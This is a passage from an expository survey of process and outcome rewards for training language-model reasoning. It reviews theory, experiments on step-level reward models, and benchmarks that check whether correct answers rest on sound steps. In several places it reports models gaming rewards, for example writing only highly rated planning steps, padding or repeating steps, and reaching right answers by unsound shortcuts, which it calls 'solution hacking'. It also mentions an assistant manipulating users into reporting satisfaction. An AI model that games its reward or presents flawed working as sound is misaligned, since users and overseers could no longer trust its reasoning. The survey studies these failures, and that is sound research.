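Their proof concerns the *Q-function*, the expected return from taking an action and then following a fixed policy. A soft Monte Carlo label estimates this return, with the completer as the fixed policy. In their counterexample, a solver first chooses method B or method C, with no reward for that choice, and then chooses between two endings. B's endings earn 1 and 0, and C's earn 2/3 and 1/2. The best plan is B with its better ending. But the fixed policy always takes the worse ending, so the Q-value of choosing B is 0 and that of choosing C is 1/2.

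| Plan | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then its better ending | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, then its better ending | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A model trained on the sum of Q-values learns to choose C and loses a third of the available reward. In the last column, the reward for each step is instead the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state before the step, and B is best again.

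Jia and colleagues show that using the advantages of any policy, even a bad one, as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and $\mu$ is the policy that supplied the advantages, then the expected sum of advantages under $\pi$ is $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$. Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the same policy maximizes both this sum and $J(\pi)$. For text, this is again potential-based shaping, with the value as the potential, because each token determines the next state and so its advantage is its reward plus the change in value. If the advantages are estimated imperfectly, the possible loss in total reward grows with the error and the number of steps.

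Theorems of this kind show what can happen rather than what usually happens, and using the PRM's score as a reward at every step did raise accuracy in *Math-Shepherd*. Still, several methods now reward progress, meaning the change a step makes to the chance of success. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. It elicits an answer just before the tool call and again after it. A right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and the call's score is the second value minus the first. A call that corrects a wrong answer therefore scores +2, and one that makes a right answer wrong scores −2. If the answer was right both times, the call scores 0, whether it was a sensible check or unnecessary.

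As in the table of Ana's tickets, progress rewards don't favor sound solutions over unsound ones that reach the same outcome. A developer who wants sound solutions therefore needs a score that measures soundness and step rewards that don't cancel out by the end. Monte Carlo labels don't measure soundness, and rewards computed as differences of potentials cancel out.

### How much outcome data can reveal

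Even a developer who only cares about answers might pay for step labels because it seems hard to work out from a final score which step earned it. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this costs surprisingly little. They take a fixed collection of solutions, each with only a total reward, and look for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible. An algorithm designed for step rewards can then use the estimates. For $n$ solutions of $H$ steps, the error in judging a policy $\pi$ is at most about

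$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant factor, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the candidate reward functions, and the true one has to be among them. Four times as much data halves the bound. The price of having only totals is a power of $H$, where earlier analyses had feared exponential growth.

The remaining quantity, $C$, measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ reaches a state and takes an action there to how often that state and action occur together in the data. For example, in a task with 20 choices between two options, the data might come from a policy that tosses a coin each time, while $\pi$ always picks the first option. If the state is the number of the current choice, $C$ is 2. If the state also includes every earlier choice, $C$ is about a million,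 because the coin-tossing policy makes the same 20 choices as $\pi$ only about once in a million attempts.

Text is like the latter case, because its states form a tree. Jia and colleagues note in their discussion of DPO that for token-level text, their notion of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The theorem still holds, but the bound becomes very weak. Step labels don't remove the difficulty, since the standard guarantees for learning from them depend on $C$ too. The theorem also applies only to data collected beforehand, whereas GRPO generates new responses throughout training.

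The theory also assumes that the total is the sum of the true step rewards, and this assumption matters more for readers of the text. If the rewards are for valid steps, the outcome data for Ana's flawed solution would show that two of its four steps are valid, and enough such totals could reveal which two. An answer check gives both solutions 1, so its results can't show which solution is sound, no matter how many are collected.

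Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about long chains. Suppose someone wants to know from final outcomes alone whether a certain step was good. Emadi assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$, below 1, of the statistical difference between a good and a bad version. If the initial difference is $\Delta^2$ and $k$ steps remain, at most $\eta^k \Delta^2$ survives at the end, and the number of outcomes needed grows in inverse proportion. With $n$ outcomes, it is possible to assess steps up to roughly

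$$k = \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

from the end. For a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, that is about 110 steps. With $\eta = 0.7$ it is about 32. Doubling the data in the 0.9 case adds fewer than seven steps. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their results are correlated. A correlation of 0.1 makes any number of them worth at most ten independent ones.

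This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. Emadi points out that in this setting the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so their guarantee no longer helps. But Emadi's result also depends on a strong assumption. The full text of a solution never loses information about an early step, since the step is still there to read. Information is lost only if texts are grouped by content, so that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" count as the same state, and if different contents tend to lead to overlapping continuations. If each content led to a different next one, $\eta$ would be 1 and no information about the early step would be lost.

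The limit is also less serious than it seems for someone who only wants the answer. In the example above, if about half of all solutions succeed, good and bad versions of a step 110 steps from the end differ in their chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Many such steps could add up, but a single one hardly affects the answer. Someone who reads the chain, however, still reads the false step, which is almost impossible to detect from the final answers.

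### When to preserve the best behaviour

Potential-based shaping guarantees that training on steps and training on outcomes favour the same actions. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for a weaker guarantee, that a model which is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{proc}}(h)$ be the set of actions that maximise the total process reward after history $h$, and let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set that maximises the outcome. The condition is

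$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{proc}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

The process reward doesn't have to be numerically accurate. If every inferior action is at least 0.1 worse for the outcome than the best one, the best action will still rank first as long as the estimated values are off by less than 0.05.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a reward breaks the condition. Their models had to identify a hidden target by paying for tools that gave uncertain clues. When rewarded for the final result, the models came close to the optimal plan. When rewarded for immediate progress at each call, they behaved more like a shortsighted rule that considers only the next clue. The researchers then let later progress count towards earlier calls, with a weight between 0 and 1. The models switched from the shortsighted rule to the optimal plan at a weight between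 0.5 and 0.7, and above about 0.95 the reward no longer broke the condition on any history in the test set. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when it read about the tools in ordinary English. These were small artificial tasks with a hand-written scorer, so they illustrate the condition but don't show how learned PRMs behave.

The condition requires only a subset, so a process reward can favor some paths over others. If a sound and an unsound continuation are equally likely to end in the right answer, both are in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$, and a process reward can favor the sound one every time and still satisfy the condition. Potential-based shaping can't favor one over the other, because it keeps the two sets identical.

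Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, built a reward model for choices of this kind. They trained it on 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces that all ended in verified correct answers, so correctness couldn't explain why one trace was better than the other. A language model compared the traces, judging whether single steps were valid and economical and how well the whole was organised. Using the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning raised task performance by up to 3.9%. Preferring some correct paths over others can evidently help the search as well, although these traces were hidden reasoning that a user wouldn't normally read.

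Other developers deliberately give up the guarantee. In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) start from potential-based shaping, with the success rate of short completions as the potential, but argue that strictly preserving the original policy is a mistake because the original reward ignores the length of the reasoning. They lower the discount factor from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 loses up to 0.08, while one that leaves it at 0.1 loses at most 0.01, so the penalty for length is largest when the model is already likely to reach the correct answer. They prove that correct solutions still receive more reward than incorrect ones. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B averaged 77.5% accuracy on five maths benchmarks, compared with 74.4% under GRPO, and used 23% fewer tokens.

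Preserving the optimal policy is therefore useful when only the answer matters, but it is a limitation when the steps matter too. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time but never a sound explanation, and a careful method is right 75% of the time and always sound when it is right. Under an outcome reward, the shortcut scores higher, with or without shaping. A bonus of 0.1 for correct solutions with sound steps raises the careful method's average reward to 0.825, above the shortcut's 0.80, so the model learns to use the careful method. For the program that counts overdue invoices, the bonus only lowers accuracy by five percentage points, but a pupil who needs the working may well accept that loss.

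## What experiments on process supervision found

Whether it is worth rewarding sound steps depends on how many correct answers come with faulty working when a model learns from answers alone. Researchers at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task in 2022. Models have become much stronger since then, and some of the newer results conflict.

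### Grade-school maths

Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters in two ways on GSM8K, a set of word problems whose final answers are all whole numbers. In the first, the model learned to imitate the written solutions that come with the dataset, so it had an example of every step but got no rewards for steps. In the second, it saw five worked examples in its prompt and otherwise learned only from final answers. In each of five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program kept those that ended in the right number, and the model trained on them. This procedure, called expert iteration, is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model imitates its own successes but isn't trained to avoid its failures.

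At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. The model trained to imitate written solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and the model trained on final answers got 23.5% wrong. The error rates were close even though a written solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer has one to four.

The models differed more in their working. People checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers from each model, and the trace error was 11.4% for the imitating model and 19.8% for the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model also wrote the solution about Tyrion's face masks with "2 days in a day". These figures are rough. Two people rated each solution, and counting only the mistakes that both marked lowers the trace errors to 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting those that either marked raises them to 18.0% and 31.7%.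 The imitating model does better under either rule, but with 200 solutions per model, chance could move each figure by several points.

Reward models improved both measures. In the table below, "chosen by" is the method for picking one solution out of the 96.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
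| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Surprisingly, replacing the answer check with an ORM as the source of reward cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% (fifth and sixth rows), even though the ORM had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues explain this by noting that the ORM's predictions at each step agreed 85% of the time with labels for whether the steps so far were correct, but only 77% of the time with its own training labels.

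The example of Ana's cinema tickets shows how that can happen. After the false step "50 − 36 = 16", the ORM's training label is still 1. To predict that label, the network would have to predict a second mistake that cancels the first. Detecting the wrong subtraction is much easier, so the network learns to do that instead, and its error happens to favour sound solutions.

Human step labels added little on top of this. The last two rows differ by less than the noise. But the PRM had labels for only 1,560 solutions and started training from the ORM's parameters, so the experiment couldn't show what a large collection of step labels would do.

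They also warned that maths may be a favourable case for rewarding answers. A wrong step in a maths problem usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour may earn a high score, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels. For their dataset, PRM800K, people working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. The labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first mistake. They mainly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one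 step in those.

The researchers tested their reward models by best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks its final answer. The PRM scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step can keep a solution from being picked. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.24.

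The PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when it had 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from. It beat both an ORM and a majority vote at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 questions from newly released exams in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

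These experiments used the PRM only to select among solutions. The researchers did not use its rewards to train the model that wrote them, and left that for later work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results, is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The difference matters because selection leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to produce solutions that the PRM scores highly, and it can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

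The PRM did make mistakes, such as missing an error in a solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution gave 1/6, based on 5 favourable outcomes out of 30. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from.

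The large PRM and ORM were also trained on different solutions, which makes them harder to compare fairly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. They trained small reward models on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: a label for each step up to the first mistake, a single label for whether the whole solution was free of mistakes, or a single label for whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Labelling whether the whole solution was free of mistakes worked noticeably better than labelling only whether the final answer was right, so an ordinary ORM's weakness comes partly from training on flawed solutions marked as correct and partly from labels that don't show where the mistake is.

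These results seem to conflict with the near-tie in 2022. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, because in their data a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and step supervision pulled ahead as more of it was used. All these tests were still scored by the share of right answers, so they are good evidence that step labels help find answers, but they don't measure how often the chosen solutions were sound.

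### Why DeepSeek avoided learned step scores

The best-known reasoning model of early 2025 used no PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by GRPO with only two rewards, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

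DeepSeek's developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Retraining a reward model would also have required more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts further reasons from DeepSeek's original report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would keep the model from finding better ones.

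R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek calculated this reward by counting words instead of using a neural network to score the reasoning. It used learned reward models for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

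*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same general distinction between PRMs and programs that check steps against fixed rules. A PRM is a learned judge, so it brings back the weaknesses RLVR removed by replacing reward models with answer checks. A rule-checking program can give feedback just as often without predicting anything.

Whether a PRM leads to reward hacking, however, depends a lot on how developers turn its scores into rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it for reinforcement learning on maths problems. When each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores, training collapsed almost at once. The models learned to write only planning steps, which the PRM rated highly, and never solved the problem.

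One response from their training had three planning steps followed by six solution steps. Four of the solution steps got negative scores, but the first planning step still received a credit of +2.54 because enough high scores came after it. Their alternative values a response by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get no credit. In practice they used a smooth approximation, which changed the first planning step's credit to −0.14.

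With this rule, training on the PRM alone reached about the same accuracy as training on answer checks, in 30% as many training steps. Adding 10% answer-based rewards produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five maths tests. Cheng and colleagues still saw other forms of reward hacking, including responses with only one reasoning step or none. Answer checks were also vulnerable, since long, highly repetitive responses that the checker marked correct could ruin a model within five updates. The tests again measured only final answers, so they don't show how training on reasoning steps affects soundness.

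### Logic problems with a formal checker

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured soundness directly using ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems. Each problem gives facts and rules about people and asks whether a statement follows, such as whether someone called Hattie gains her community's respect. They removed the problems whose answer was "uncertain", so every remaining answer was true or false.

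Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was first trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On the hard problems, its share of correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%. The share of responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning, as judged by a larger language model, rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which was about 20% before training and 24% afterwards. Training on answers roughly doubled the number of correct answers, but the reasoning behind them was barely more likely to be sound. Correct answers with faulty reasoning grew from 37% of all responses to 69%.

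The researchers then changed the reward. The model had to write each step both in ordinary language and in a fixed format that gave the conclusion in logical notation, the rule used, and the earlier facts or steps it relied on. A formal prover, a program that checks logical deductions, tested every step. A response earned 1 if the answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was right but some step failed, and 0.1 if only the format was right.

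This reward raised soundness to 76.07%, with 92.97% of the answers correct. On a separate set of harder problems, soundness was 56.10%, compared with 11.87% for the model trained on answers. Accuracy didn't fall in either case.

A formal checker doesn't help if the model can't write in a form the checker can process. When the researchers asked the same model for complete proofs in the programming language Lean, only 13.77% of its responses to the hard problems earned the full reward, and soundness reached just 33.11%. The few proofs that passed often consisted of a single general-purpose command that had little connection to the reasoning in words.

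Some of the gain could come from clearer presentation, because the fixed format makes the model spell out small steps and what each relies on, and a judge may find such text easier to approve. But the gap of 54 percentage points is probably too large for presentation alone to explain.

### When training on answers improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a reward for answers does favour sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

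$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning is more likely to succeed, so that $\alpha > \beta$, the first average is positive and the second negative. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the program checks only the answer.

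The theorem concerns averages, which in the logic experiment hide a large difference among unsound responses. Before training, $p$ was 0.09. If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is about 0.41. Leaving out the small reward for format, the average advantage is +1.08 for sound responses and −0.11 for unsound ones. The average for unsound responses is close to zero because it combines a large group with the right answer, which gets +1.08, the same as sound responses, and a large group with the wrong answer, which gets −0.92. The model therefore mostly learns which unsound responses end in the right answer.

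That fits what happened. By the same calculation, $\beta$ was about 0.89 after training, so unsound reasoning had become a good way of reaching the right answer. Wen and colleagues expected $\beta$ to fall during training, but acknowledged that their assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to produce correct answers.

Their own experiments concerned a different puzzle. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. By that measure, a model trained by RLVR beats its untrained base model for small K, but the base model often catches up when K is large. Some researchers had concluded that the training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes were right answers with bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", which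 counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too:

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses and $D$ is the number with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. Replacing $D$ with the number of correct answers gives ordinary Pass@K. Suppose four of ten responses have the correct answer, but only one of those four also has correct reasoning. With five attempts, Pass@K is 98% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

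They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using an eight-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning in each response several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the RLVR model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on two easier tests, and the RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

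In the researchers' own training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and continued to rise, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

### Learning to check steps from answers

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to find mistakes in other models' solutions. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a problem and a finished solution. The model reasoned about the solution, labelled each step as valid or invalid, and predicted whether the final answer was right. Its reward depended only on that last prediction.

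With 3,200 training examples, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. A seven-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, and one trained on labels from completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, scored 28.9. Training improved the model's step-checking by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it did not.

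This resembles the ORM of 2022, which learned to recognise correct steps because that was the easiest way to predict the answer. Fan and colleagues derive a condition for when to expect the effect. Let $D$ be whether the answer is right, $Y$ the true step labels, $R$ what the model can tell before reasoning and $Z$ its written reasoning. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

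The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning must contain about the steps. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the model were given the validity of every step.

If the two outcomes are equally likely at the start, the first term is 1 bit. An error rate of 10% makes the second about 0.47 bits. In maths, the step labels nearly determine the outcome, so the third term might be 0.1 bits, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. For an agent that can fail a task even when every action is reasonable, the third term might be 0.6 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps. Gains on agent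 tasks were indeed smaller, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for the three models tested.

The effect also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the logic experiment, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate mistakes peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without properly working out where the mistake was. Both abilities improved and then levelled off in a version of the model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

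All this produces a better checker, but not yet a model that writes sound solutions. The reward also fails in a familiar way when a solution reaches the right answer through a mistake, because a checker that notices the mistake and therefore predicts that the answer is wrong gets no reward.

### Rewarding only the steps

One recent experiment found better answers but worse reasoning after training on steps, the opposite of the logic study's pattern. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. Their process reward was the share of a response's steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's solution. They compared it with a reward for the final answer and with weighted mixtures of the two, and assessed the reasoning of some of the models on a separate sample of 45 problems.

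| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.13% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% |

The model trained only on steps had the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. Its responses were often too long, sometimes repeated steps, and could digress before returning to the right calculation. The reward may encourage this, because a response with three of four steps matching the reference scores 0.75, and repeating one of the matching steps would raise the score to 0.8. The researchers penalised responses with more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference, but a response could still include some padding without being penalised.

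The training did have benefits. When asked how much crepe paper would go around the edge of a 20-by-15-foot room, the model trained on answers calculated the area, while the model trained on steps added up the sides and got 70 feet. Giving the final answer a weight of 10% kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy and seems to have restored the quality of the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they added a small amount of answer checking to a PRM.

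These figures need more caution than any others here. Each is from a single training run, and the difference between 22% and 40% amounts to eight problems. The paper's abstract also contradicts its own table by describing the steps-only model's reasoning as more valid. Strangest, only 64% of that model's steps on the 45 problems matched the reference, compared with 79% for the untrained model, even though training had rewarded matching steps. The experiment shows a plausible way for a step reward to go wrong, but not how large the effect is.

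### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments that report both figures can be put on one scale, the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judges accepted.

| Experiment | Trained on | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, grade-school maths | Final answers | 80% |
| Uesato and colleagues, grade-school maths | Imitation of written solutions | 89% |
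| Chen and colleagues, hard logic problems | Nothing further | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues, hard logic problems | Final answers | 24% |
| Chen and colleagues, hard logic problems | Formally checked steps | 82% |
| Chen and colleagues, knights and knaves | Final answers | 51–69% |
| Chen and colleagues, knights and knaves | Formally checked steps | 83–92% |

The last two rows come from puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The ranges cover puzzles with two to eight people. The model, training method and judge were the same as for the hard logic problems, so changing the task alone can change the result of answer-based training from 24% to 69%.

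One likely reason is that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer more easily on some tasks than on others. A guess on a true-or-false question has an even chance of being right, while a puzzle with five islanders has 32 possible solutions and an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. When there are more possible answers, $\beta$ tends to be lower, and checking the answer discourages unsound reasoning more strongly. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Soundness was lowest for the puzzles with eight people, which have the most possible solutions but are also the hardest. On the true-or-false questions, unsound reasoning was right 89% of the time, whereas guessing alone would be right about half the time.

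The starting model also matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes. When 9% of responses are sound, most of those that pass the answer check are unsound, and training reinforces them too. If the model already reasons carefully, more of the responses that pass are sound. Weak initial reasoning could be why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did poorly in two unrelated experiments, although neither isolates the cause.

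Step rewards differ just as much in what they check. A formal prover tests whether each conclusion follows, whatever route the model takes. Comparing calculations with a reference solution gives no credit for a valid alternative and has no check on repetition except a limit on length. A PRM can accept any route, but it may misjudge text unlike its training data. If "process rewards" helped in one study and hurt in another, the difference may be due more to the checker than to rewarding steps.

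Finally, the judges applied different standards. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark a step if it contained incorrect information or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing that step. Wen and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. Suppose a model solves Ana's problem by writing "4 × 9 = 36, so each gets 10 dollars". Both statements are true, so the solution could pass under the first standard, but it would fail under the second because it leaves out the steps in between.

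This could affect the comparison on the AIME exams. If the base model tends to skip steps and the trained model writes everything out, a judge that requires completeness will favour the trained model even when both took the right approach. Mistaken approvals should instead help the base model catch up, because with 1,024 attempts, a single flawed solution that the judge approves is enough to count as a success. The base model did not catch up on these exams even when Wen and colleagues counted reasoning as correct if any one of several checks approved it. An overly lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the trained model's lead, but a bias against terse solutions still might.

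## Evaluating the path as well as the answer

Most maths and science benchmarks check only a model's final answers, as an outcome reward does. A high score shows that the model can produce right answers to questions like these, but not whether its steps would convince a reader or how it would do on a similar problem that has no shortcut.

For example, suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive numbers whose product is 1, and the question is which sign belongs in the gap:

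$$\frac{x^2+y^2}{z}+\frac{x^2+z^2}{y}+\frac{y^2+z^2}{x}\quad(\ ?\ )\quad x+y+z+3$$

If all three numbers are 1, both sides equal 6. If they are 2, 1 and ½, the left side is 14.875 and the right side is 6.5. A model that tries these two cases and answers "≥" gets full marks, but it hasn't shown that the left side is never smaller.

The problem is a rewritten version of one in a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. One judge model checks the final answer. Four others look for conclusions drawn from a few cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation mistakes, and a solution has to pass all five. The weakest judge, the one for calculation mistakes, matched human labels only 71% of the time, but the other three step judges matched them more than 90% of the time. The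 project's leaderboard, IneqMath (2025), includes these scores:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 73.0% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four models when only their answers are scored, but first when their steps count too. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 score almost the same on answers but differ widely on soundness.

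Human graders found a similar gap. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students checked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems, but their reasoning was sound on only 39.7%. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

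Those scores are now out of date. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) scored just under 5% on its proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 edition. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), a solution to an IMO 2026 problem earned the full 7 points only if the argument was complete, and Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems by that standard.

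Research problems are harder. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which 30 mathematicians assessed proofs of ten unpublished results. The best system solved six. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases and notation from an earlier paper without citing it, a fault that even a perfect check of the logic would miss.

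### Solution hacking

A model that can write a complete proof may still take a shortcut when a question asks only for an answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (August 2026) measure how often this happens and call it *solution hacking*. Let $C(q)$ be the ability that problem $q$ is meant to test, and $M(q)$ the set of methods that experts accept as ways of using it. A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but an essential step replaces $C(q)$ with a shortcut outside $M(q)$. An unusual route isn't necessarily a hack, because $M(q)$ can include methods that the reference solution doesn't use.

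Three tests put the definition into practice:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test, and not just an incidental one?
- Does it bypass the tested ability, as opposed to using it in a different way?
- Does the reasoning only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions, without establishing that it is the answer?

A solution is a hack if all three answers are yes. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped. Two more calculations would have ruled out thallium carbonate (87% metal) and thallium nitrate (77%), but the model didn't do them. In a similar problem about an iron salt, the model also tried a candidate, but that solution counts as clean because the model had first derived an equation from the data and then used it to exclude the alternatives.

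To build an automatic judge, the researchers collected 300 solutions to hard problems, about 100 each in maths, physics and chemistry. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions, and an early version of the judge had flagged 107 of them. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, 21 PhD experts labelled the solutions as hacked or clean, with one expert per solution. They labelled 35.2% as hacked, but this isn't an estimate of the usual rate, because the researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions.

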